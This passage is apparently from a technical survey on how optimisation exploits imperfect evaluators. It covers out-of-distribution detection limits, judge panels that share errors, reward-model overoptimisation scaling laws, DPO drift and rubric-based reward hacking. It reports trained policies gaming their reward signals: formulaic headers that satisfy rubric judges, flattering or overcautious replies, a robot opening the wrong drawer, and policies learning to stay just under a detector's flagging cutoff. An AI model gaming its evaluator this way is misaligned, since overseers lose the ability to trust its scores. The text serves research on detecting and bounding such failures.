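In a simple example, familiar cases are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the new source always produces one particular number in that range, which the familiar source never produces. A tenth of the cases to be sorted are new. A detector that flagged only that number would make no mistakes, but the number can't be learned from the training cases, because any finite sample leaves gaps everywhere. If the detector flags a share m of the range, it wrongly flags 0.9m of all cases and can expect to miss 0.1(1 − m), for a total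 error of 0.1 + 0.8m. This error is lowest when m is 0, which means flagging nothing and is the same as having no detector. More generally, if a share α of the cases is new, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α), or 9% in this example, for every pair of sources that don't overlap.

Detection becomes possible if no new case ever comes within a known distance τ of a familiar one. The detector can then draw a ball of radius τ around each training case, pass everything inside the balls and flag the rest. It never passes a new case, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the number of training cases grows. One can calculate in advance how many training cases are enough, provided the familiar cases lie in a region of known, limited size. If they may be spread over any distance, the method still works eventually, but one cannot set a limit on the number in advance.

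Even when the number of training cases needed to cover a space can be calculated, it can be impractically large. If each dimension is divided into tenths, putting a training case in every cell takes at least 10 cases in one dimension and 10 billion in ten, and language models have thousands of features. Real data fills only a small part of such a space, which reduces the number of cases needed by an unknown amount.

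Garov and Chaudhuri also show that knowing a limit on how sharply the new source's probability changes from place to place can be enough, even without a gap. Under such a limit, if the sources don't overlap, little of the new source can lie close to familiar cases. They suggest that practical detectors do well on standard tests because the test data happens to have convenient properties like this.

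The paper doesn't deal with optimisation, but a policy in training seems likely to violate these conditions. Its first outputs come from the reference policy, so they are as familiar as possible. Training then changes the policy in many small steps, and there is no reason for its outputs to jump across a gap. Training can also concentrate the policy on a few highly rated outputs, creating the kind of sharp peak that a limit on sharpness excludes. If developers subtract points for flagged outputs, the policy will score highest with outputs that fall just short of the cutoff for flagging. Some changes are still abrupt, such as a switch from English to Hungarian, and a distance detector has a fair chance of catching those.

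### Why a panel's disagreement misses shared errors

A panel may partly address the problem of features, since its members can have different features and training. If they disagree about a case, at least one of them is wrong. But agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they may all make the same mistake, as several safety judges did on some harmful requests.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that ratings alone can't tell these apart. Write judge j's rating of an output as its true quality plus the judge's error:

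r_j = q + e_j.

Adding any number h to the quality q and subtracting it from every judge's error e_j changes no rating, since (q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j. Suppose five judges give a flattering reply 7.9, 8, 8, 8 and 8.1. The reply may deserve an 8 and the judges may be very accurate, or it may deserve a 3 and they may all overrate it by about 5 points. Both explanations fit the five ratings equally well, so nothing computed from the ratings can favour one over the other. Choosing between them requires a verdict from outside the panel or a further assumption about how the judges err.

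How much a panel hides depends on how closely its members' errors are related. Let there be J judges whose errors each have variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between any two. The panel's mean rating then has an error with variance

(1/J²) × (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²),

where the first term comes from each judge's own error and the second from the pairs. With five judges, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, this is (5 + 18)/25 = 0.92. Each judge's error consists of the error of the panel mean plus that judge's deviation from the mean, and on average the variances of these two parts add up to σ². The expected disagreement is therefore 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, if no judge is generally more generous than the others.

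| Correlation between judges' errors | Error variance of the panel mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Among panels whose judges are equally accurate individually, those that disagree most have the most accurate averages. When the correlation is 0.9, the usual standard error calculated from the spread of the five ratings is about 0.14 points, but the mean is typically off by 0.96. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, since the average of a hundred would still have an error variance of 0.90.

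Disagreement is still useful for comparing cases. If judges trained on clear counters each guess separately about vases, a vase will make them disagree, which flags the case. This fails when the same training has led them all to the same wrong guess.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found both in real reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch, differing only in the random seed, and turned each copy into five reward models. The 25 reward models for a task had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when they rated 16 outputs, two models built from different copies gave the top rating to different outputs more than half the time, for both summaries and chat replies. Models built from the same copy agreed more, and so shared more mistakes. The models' rankings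 of a policy's outputs also diverged as the policy was trained on one model's ratings and its outputs changed.

Yet some bad outputs got good ratings from every reward model in a panel. One was a wordy reply that never addressed the request. Policies trained on the panels' ratings learned to write summaries that were too short when the panel rated factual accuracy and too long when it rated general quality. Chat assistants overused stock formats. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that panels reduce reward hacking (earning high ratings by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes) but do not eliminate it.

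Acting on disagreement has brought little measurable benefit so far. Afrin and Shihab had panels choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Picking the answer with the highest average rating from five judges gave a correct answer to 12 problems, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement raised this to 13. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. They also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which a panel's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Using that uncertainty to choose which comparisons people should label worked no better than choosing at random.

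### Mistakes in the outside reference

Noise in the outside verdict makes the judges' errors look larger, as in any audit, and also makes them look shared. If the outside verdict rates one answer 2 points too low, all five judges will appear to have rated it 2 points too high, as if they had made the same mistake.

If the reference's errors have variance τ² and are independent of the judges' errors, they add τ² to the apparent error variance of the panel mean but don't change how much the judges disagree with each other. For example, if five judges have independent errors of variance 1, their mean has an error variance of 0.2. If the reference also has an error variance of 1, the panel's error variance appears to be 1.2, and the judges' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5 instead of zero. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits of real models, four judges were equivalent to only about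 1.5 independent ones. The reference was another learned judge, so some of that apparent overlap may have come from the reference's errors.

A second reference can remove the noise. Call the error of the panel mean ē and the errors of the two references η₁ and η₂. One measures the panel's apparent error against each reference, multiplies the two results for each answer and averages the products over many answers. With all errors centred on zero, the average is

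E[(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂)] = Var(ē),

because the products of independent errors average out to zero and only ē² is left. For the five independent judges, each reference alone gives 1.2, but the two together give the correct 0.2. In simulations where the true value was 0.625, the method was never off by more than 0.002, however noisy the references were.

The method depends on the three errors being independent, which the researchers can guarantee in simulations. If the two references share a mistake that the panel doesn't make, the panel still looks worse than it is. A mistake that the panel shares with both references is much more dangerous. For the panel with a correlation of 0.9, suppose the shared part of the judges' errors, which has a variance of 0.9, is a weakness for flattery that both references also have. That part cancels in both differences, so the method reports an error variance of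 0.02 when the true value is 0.92.

Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a learned judge. When they compared two learned judges from different model families, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests, which have no exact checker. The negative correlation means the judges tended to rank answers in opposite orders, so at least one of them was a poor reference for open-ended requests.

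### Two tests on trained policies

Plaut and colleagues tested whether detectors help when training has left the goal ambiguous, using the CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of getting the coin. They let the agent ask for help in levels where the coin had moved. Once it asked, a mentor who knew the real goal took over for the rest of the level. The researchers compared rules for when to ask by the average reward at each rate of asking, against a baseline of deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

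A panel of networks and Deep SVDD, applied either to the screen image or to the agent's features, did no better than the random baseline. Two simple rules did best. Under the first, the agent asks when the probability of its preferred action falls below a cutoff. Under the second, it asks at random, with the same small probability at every time step. A level is likely to run long when the agent has missed the coin, and the second rule makes the agent more likely to ask in long levels. With a 1% chance per step, it will have asked in 39% of levels that last 50 steps and in 99% of those that last 500.

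Asking late works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. An earlier study from the same project, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), also found that an agent did better if it asked for help when unsure of its action than if it never asked. However, the agent started asking repeatedly only after it had made its mistake, which would be too late if the mistake were smashing a vase.

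Plaut says the results were poor because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones OOD researchers usually study. Another reason may be that nearly every test level has its coin in a new place, so a perfect OOD detector would flag nearly all of them. To use a limited number of requests well, the agent has to know which of these levels it will fail. In some of them it may pick up the coin by accident on its way to the wall, so it needs no help there even though the level is new, as with the orange mug.

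A distance detector did much better on chatbots. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM that squeezes each reply into a compressed list of features before rating it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y),

where X is the pair of replies, S their compressed features and Y people's choice between them. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards features that predict what people prefer, the second penalises whatever else the features retain about the replies, and β sets the balance.

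To detect reward hacking, the method treats replies written before reinforcement learning as familiar and computes each later reply's Mahalanobis distance from them. If the features are normally distributed, the squared distance has a known distribution. With 100 features, it averages 100 for familiar replies and exceeds 136 for only 1%. The method flags a reply if fewer than 1% of familiar replies would be as far away.

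Across four language models and fifteen datasets, replies that exploited the reward model lay far from the familiar ones, while normal replies stayed close. In training with an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged replies was low at first and then rose sharply. Detection depended on both the measure and the features used. Straight-line distance and the angle between feature lists failed to separate the two groups, and outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably indicate hacking.

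Miao and colleagues identified hacked replies by asking GPT-4 to look for known patterns: excessive caution, missing the point, and wordy or repetitive text. Their results therefore provide little evidence about kinds of hacking that GPT-4 would overlook. They also passed the features through an extra step that makes hacked replies stand out more. In some training runs they subtracted points for distance, and the share of flagged replies stayed very low. A policy trained to avoid a detector's flags will get few of them, so GPT-4's preference for the replies from those runs is better evidence than the low share of flags.

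The two tests differ in too many ways to say for certain why one detector worked and the others didn't. In the CoinRun test, detectors were scored by the reward they earned, while none of the InfoRM results compares flagging with random checks. The hacked replies were also extreme, after long training had pushed them towards whatever the reward model overrated, whereas the CoinRun agent was behaving as usual in a slightly altered level.

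But the answer probably depends partly on what the features had to represent. People's choices between replies depend on things like caution and relevance, so a reward model trained on those choices has features for them, and a wildly overcautious reply gets an extreme value on the features for caution. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always next to the wall, so the agent could do well without representing the two separately, just as the image classifier could do well without telling cats from dogs. One could test this explanation by training InfoRM on comparisons in which both replies are always equally cautious. If it is right, overcautious replies should no longer stand out.

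## Measuring how optimisation changes the evaluator's accuracy

Replies that exploit the evaluator may become common only late in training, so an earlier audit can miss them. To track the evaluator's accuracy through training, researchers need reference judgements at every stage, and getting those from people is expensive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labellers with a gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of replies to written instructions, marking the higher-scoring one in each pair as better. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and tested each as the proxy evaluator. They optimised a policy for high proxy scores, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning. They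 also scored the same replies with the gold model, but did not give the policy those scores.

As they optimised harder, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. They call this overoptimisation.

### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted both scores against the policy's distance from the reference policy, which is its state before optimisation. The usual measure of this distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

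KL = the average of log(π(x) / π₀(x)) over outputs x of the optimised policy,

where π(x) is the probability of x under the optimised policy, π₀(x) is its probability under the reference policy, and the logarithm is natural. If every output the policy now produces is ten times as likely as it used to be, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

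For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so they used its square root, d = √KL. Two formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the reference policy's average:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Each combination of method and proxy has its own fitted α and β. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate at which the gold score improves, and β sets how quickly that rate falls as d increases. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Its α is the gain in gold score at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero.

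Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

For best-of-n with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where KL is 4. Choosing the best of about 147 candidates reaches this point.

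| Candidates drawn | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score would return to its starting value at about 24 million candidates. Halving β would double both the peak's height and its distance, so the peak would then come at that number of candidates.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking only at results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

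### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had higher peaks. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same and β fell as the proxy grew.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both, so in this comparison the larger policy exploited the proxy's mistakes no more than the smaller one did.

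More preference data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training on the same data four times did not.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If that trend continues beyond 300,000 comparisons, repeating the improvement they got between 600 and 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted nearly as well, and under that formula it would take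 150 million. On either formula, adding more data of the same kind soon stops being a practical way to raise the peak. Their theory also implies that the largest useful KL grows only with the logarithm of M.

Collecting new comparisons *during* training may work better, since they can cover the replies the policy has started to write. Suppose a developer splits the journey into k equal stages and retrains the proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same at every stage, Gao and colleagues' formula gives a total of

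k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than a single stage would give. They did not test this, and it can't hold for very large k, because the formula breaks down over short distances.

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to where it started. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not improve the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. It also made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may depend heavily on the training settings.

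Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare different methods of optimisation. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL than best-of-n before its gold score peaked. This needn't mean that it had optimised harder, because KL counts every change in the policy, including changes unrelated to quality. Suppose a policy used to begin one reply in a hundred with "Certainly" and now begins all of them that way, with no other change. Its KL from the original policy is log 100, about 4.6, which is about the same as for choosing the best of 270 candidates. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

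### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Some training methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly to fit people's choices between pairs of replies. In effect, the policy is its own evaluator, and its rating of a reply x is proportional to log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and two related methods. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one from the dataset. Policies that could move far from the reference policy often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised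 the most.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well.

Rafailov and colleagues give an explanation close to the problem of the vase. Suppose there are three possible replies, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference policy. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares C with anything. DPO fits this data perfectly whenever the policy makes A and B equally likely, whether it gives each a 50% chance or gives each a 0.01% chance and writes C the rest of the time. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were absent from the data. The policy can therefore drift to an outcome that no evaluator has assessed, let alone rated highly.

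### Training on rubrics

For tasks like medical advice, developers increasingly score replies with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model judges whether the reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the model's answers to a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, about 22 points from its peak.

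In nearly all of the disagreements, the training judge accepted a criterion that the stronger judge rejected. At step 600 this happened for 41.5% of all medical criteria, and the reverse happened for 2.5%. By then the policy was filling its answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists, which meet criteria like "well-organized" whatever the content. To counter this, Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always earn a reward. Gold scores peaked at about the same level but declined less afterwards. On science questions, the average gold score late in training was as much as 7 points higher.

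A gap between two curves combines what the policy is learning now with errors that were there all along. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) look only at criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the last check, and measure the share that a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejects. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

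Inconsistent judging may account for some of the starting figure of 39%. A judge that grades inconsistently will newly credit some criteria by chance even if the policy hasn't changed, and many of those credits will be wrong. The rise in the figure is therefore better evidence of exploitation than its level.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect trouble without a judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the same answers became once they hid the rubric. The smaller this drop, the more closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble the ones it would write to the rubric. The drop reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the panel's peak in all four main runs, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training. However, it can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

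### When the gold score keeps rising

In all these experiments, a falling gold score revealed the problem. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the gold score would not have revealed it.

Researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer in a stack. The evaluator was Robometer, a reward model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has followed its instructions. Training on its ratings raised the success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, while the share of runs in which the robot failed by opening the upper drawer instead rose from 14.1% to 25.0%. Training on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised the success rate by 13.9 percentage points and hardly changed how often the robot failed by opening the wrong drawer.

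Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure was high because wrong-drawer runs made up just 17% of the failures at the start, and most of the others were feeble attempts that any evaluator would rate low. By the definition used for audits, wrong-drawer runs are a type that Robometer can't assess, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show this.

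Training made that type more common. Under an idealised form of training with a KL penalty, the new share of any kind of outcome is

old share × (average of e^(tr) for that kind) / (average of e^(tr) for all runs),

where r is the rating and t is how hard one optimises. When t is small, a kind of outcome becomes more common if its average rating is above the overall average. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, so both had to grow, and they grew at the expense of the feeble attempts. If every run scored exactly the average for its kind, a t of 2 would take successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, which is not far from what happened.

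Even if Robometer's accuracy against each kind of failure stayed the same, the new mix alone would lower its overall accuracy from 85% to about 78%.

The rule can also be used to predict the effect of training before it starts, by running the untrained policy a few hundred times, labelling the outcomes and comparing their average ratings. In a second task, stacking cubes, wrong stacks had to be compared with correct ones, because a robot that picks up the wrong cube would otherwise have picked up the right one. Under the rule, one of three arrangements was dangerous. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine of the main studies, and Luo and colleagues had made seven of them in advance.

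The effect also appeared on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before training, 24% after training on Robometer and 10% after training on the simulator's record.

The check depends on someone thinking of wrong-drawer runs as a kind of outcome, and the people who measured only success had not done so. If training is intense enough, the runs with the very highest ratings become the most common and success can fall, as happened in some of Luo and colleagues' other experiments.

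### Training a second policy on the same ratings

When a policy performs well during training, the evaluator has been tested only on the outcomes that policy reached. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied a way to test it on others. They trained a policy and a reward model together, with the reward model learning from the policy's behaviour. Then they froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. If the new policy scored badly on the true reward, which they knew because they had written it, the reward model had been good enough for the first policy but had not captured the task. Another group had tried a small version of this on Atari games in 2018.

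One of their environments was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The longer they trained the first policy between rounds of comparisons, the better it ran and the worse the new policies did. This is probably because a well-trained first policy produces almost only good running, so the reward model learns to tell good running from slightly better running and gets few examples of the progress from flailing to running. Its ratings are then of little use to a new policy, which starts out flailing.

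The other main example was a grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first policy rarely left that room, so the reward model was trained on few examples from the outer room and rated it more or less arbitrarily. Some squares in the outer room got higher ratings than anything in the inner one. Unlike the first policy, many new policies sought out those squares and stayed there, earning almost no true reward.

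Averaging five reward models eliminated these failures in the grid, because a square that one model overrated by accident seldom got a high rating from the other four. Averaging helps less when all the models share the mistake. The effect of extra training for the first policy did not appear in another, simpler grid. McKinney and colleagues caution that what helped in these small environments may not help in large ones.

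If a new policy finds a spurious high rating, that proves one exists. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the new policy may just have explored in the same places as the first.

### Noise or a case outside the range?

A fall in the gold score may mean that the policy has moved outside the proxy's range. Gao and colleagues interpret β in a similar way, as reflecting mostly extremal Goodhart effects, which occur as replies leave the proxy's training distribution. They attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to regressional effects, which come from ordinary noise.

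They have a good argument for part of this. When the noise and the gold scores are independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier regressional example, noise cannot make the gold score fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error cannot make it fall either.

Other kinds of noise can make the true reward fall. In the earlier selection example, the evaluator gave 1% of candidates ratings unrelated to their value, and the quality of the winner rose and then collapsed. Suppose the evaluator misreads that 1% at random, so that no visible feature sets them apart. Every type of case then has a tiny average error and lies inside the range, but the curve still falls as before. The true reward can also fall while the proxy remains as accurate as ever, because optimisation has used up the improvements that the two rewards share.

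Training may select outputs that the evaluator happened to overrate, or outputs of a type it cannot assess. To tell which has happened, the researcher can repeat the test at each stage of training, using fresh examples of every type of output that has become common. These examples must not have been selected for their ratings. If the evaluator's errors on them are within the tolerance, it can assess that type and happened to overrate the selected outputs. If the errors are larger, it cannot assess that type.

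With best-of-n, the losing candidates can serve as fresh examples. Fresh examples are harder to get with reinforcement learning, because training has shaped every output the policy produces. They have to come from elsewhere, such as people or a policy trained on a different proxy. The earlier split between supported and unsupported responses helps somewhat, because it sorts responses by a feature that doesn't depend on the gold score, but those responses still came from the policy being trained.

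Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted the training judge's mistakes. In about 36%, the reply met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge read something into the reply that wasn't there, and 29% were loose matches, such as accepting a related concept. These shares barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have found more mistakes of the same kinds rather than new kinds. However, a mistake can be recognised only after the panel has given its verdict, so these categories can't define the range of replies the judge is able to assess.

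*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) gives a formula for the early part of the curve, but this doesn't settle the matter either. With human ratings as the reference, it predicts a gain of A√KL + B·KL, the same shape as the best-of-n formula. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. B depends on how the relation between the two kinds of rating bends, and is zero if they are jointly normal. Both are estimated from a few hundred rated examples before any optimisation. The predictions did well on held-out examples, but only up to a KL of 0.1, less than the 0.19 from choosing the better of two candidates.

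Choi and colleagues say that the formula is only local, and the example with the 1% shows why. In that example, A is about 1.35, and B is exactly zero because everything is symmetrical. Extended to the best of 1,000 candidates, the formula would predict a gain of about 3.3, but the true gain is 0.8.

### What the gold model gets wrong

In experiments like those of Gao and colleagues, the gold model's score is correct by definition. In one of their examples, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 candidates, the proxy rated "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 30,000, the proxy's top answer was a sentence about potholes being a structural vulnerability, and the gold model gave it 0.55. Anyone who knows the riddle would say the second answer is worse, but it counts as an improvement in the experiment.

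When the gold score falls, the policy has reached outcomes that the proxy couldn't assess but that the gold model could assess and rated low. If neither model can assess a reply and both give it a high score, the experiment counts the reply as a success. This may happen often, because the proxy learned from the gold model's labels and both started from similar language models. Gao and colleagues mention the possible correlation between reward models as a limitation, along with the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. They also say that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and that the formulas may not hold for models that are.

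Using a stronger judge in place of the gold model has the same limitation. Yang and colleagues correctly argue that a constant bias in their stronger judge couldn't have made its score fall while the other judge's score rose, but they acknowledge that a bias that changes with the policy could. If the stronger judge penalised long, formulaic answers more than doctors do, its score would fall faster than the quality of the advice.

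Changing the reference can even reverse which model is preferred. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a policy trained with their better judge to the model it started from. Strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, but those without it preferred the original model and rated the trained one lower on factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. The comparison with the rubric could not reveal these weaknesses, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included.

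Researchers can also plant a flaw in the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by adding known biases. Researchers then know what the policy is likely to exploit, without relying on a gold model to detect it. But they can only plant flaws that somebody can recognise.

None of these experiments therefore contains a case that nobody can assess, and it is hard to see how one could, since the researchers would have no way to score the result. They could imitate such a case by hiding the gold scores from the people running the experiment until those people had committed to a judgement about where the proxy failed. This would test how well people cope without a reference judgement, but only on cases where one exists.

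## Bounding the error on cases outside the evaluator's range

A gold model can score a policy's new outputs only after the policy has produced them, and only if it can assess them. A developer without reference judgements of the new outputs can still use an audit of the old ones to estimate an upper bound on the evaluator's error. That bound depends on an assumption that optimisation may break.

Suppose a reward model rates replies from 0 to 1, and an audit of the reference policy's replies finds that the model's root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared error, is 0.2. The developer plans to use best-of-16.

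### Reweighting the old errors

Best-of-16 draws its candidates from the reference policy but makes highly rated replies more common. Let w(x) = π(x)/π₀(x) be the weight of a reply x, meaning how many times as likely it is under the new policy π as under the reference policy π₀. If e(x) is the rating minus the reference judgement, the average size of the error under the new policy equals the average of w(x)·|e(x)| over the reference policy's replies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two RMS values:

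average of |e| under π ≤ √(average of w² under π₀) × √(average of e² under π₀).

The weights w average 1, so the average of their squares is 1 + χ², where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of (w − 1)². The new average error is therefore at most √(1 + χ²) times the old RMS error.

Under best-of-n, a reply that outranks a share u of the reference policy's replies has weight n·uⁿ⁻¹. For n = 16, the weight is 16 at the top and about 0.0005 at the median. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 225/31, or 7.26, for n = 16. The bound is therefore √(1 + 7.26) × 0.2 = 0.57.

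That is a weak guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1, and from best-of-50 onwards the bound exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing. But no method can do much better in every case without further assumptions. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that for every method that picks a reply using samples from the reference policy and an imperfect reward model, there are cases where its replies fall short of some better policy's by at least a quarter of √(1 + χ²) times the RMS error. Here χ² measures how far the better policy is from the reference policy, and 1 + χ² is at least 16.

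An assumption about large errors gives a tighter bound. An error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, roughly, large errors are no more common than under a normal curve with a standard deviation of σ. Formally, if the errors average zero under the reference policy, the average of e^(λe) must be at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ. (In these exponents, the raised e is the error.) For any two policies and any positive λ,

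λ × (average error under π) ≤ KL + log(average of e^(λe) under π₀).

Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, the last term is at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ bounds the average error by KL/λ + λσ²/2. This bound is smallest when λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals √(2σ²·KL). Mroueh uses this inequality to limit how much the rating can rise, but it also applies to the error. For best-of-16, KL is at most 1.84, so with σ = 0.2 the bound is 0.38.

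This figure is an upper limit on the average overrating, in which errors in opposite directions cancel, whereas 0.57 is an upper limit on the average size of the errors. This figure is also close to the worst case. If all 16 replies were equally good and the errors were normally distributed, the winner's rating would be too high by 0.35 on average.

But an RMS error of 0.2 doesn't guarantee a sub-Gaussian parameter of 0.2. Suppose the reward model gives 2% of replies a 1 when they deserve a 0, gives another 2% a 0 when they deserve a 1, and rates the rest correctly and below 1. The RMS error is √0.04, or 0.2. A sample of 100 replies includes at least one overrated reply 87% of the time, so the winner of best-of-100 is overrated by 0.87 on average. The KL bound with a parameter of 0.2 would give 0.54, which is too low. The first bound gives 1.42, which is correct but uninformative because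 no reply is overrated by more than 1.

Optimisation is most likely to break this assumption about the tail. A wider search finds rarer replies, and an audit of a few hundred replies can't show how large the errors are among those that occur once in a million.

### Outputs the old policy never produced

Best-of-n can only select replies that the reference policy generated, so its weights never exceed n. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If a new type of reply had probability δ under the reference policy and makes up a share s of the trained policy's output, that type alone contributes at least s²/δ to 1 + χ².

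The table assumes that s is 5% and that training changed nothing else about the policy. Both bounds start from 0.2.

| Old probability of the new type | 1 + χ² | Reweighting bound | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.16 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25.9 | 1.02 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,501 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The KL bound stays small for longer because it assumes that errors remain sub-Gaussian even among replies too rare for anyone to have audited. When the old probability is zero, the KL divergence is also infinite, and Mroueh's theorem excludes the case.

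In the last row, the audit would have found an RMS error of 0.2 whether the evaluator rates the new type perfectly or gets every case wrong. The audit therefore places no limit on the error on these replies, which is the formal sense in which the evaluator "cannot assess" them. The same was true of the vase example, since runs with a clear counter were compatible with any value of k.

The error can be small even when the bound is infinite. The coffee robot's evaluator had never seen an orange mug and still rated that run correctly. For a language model, the bound is rarely infinite, because the model usually gives every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. But on a scale of width 1, a bound of 10 is no more informative than an infinite one, because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

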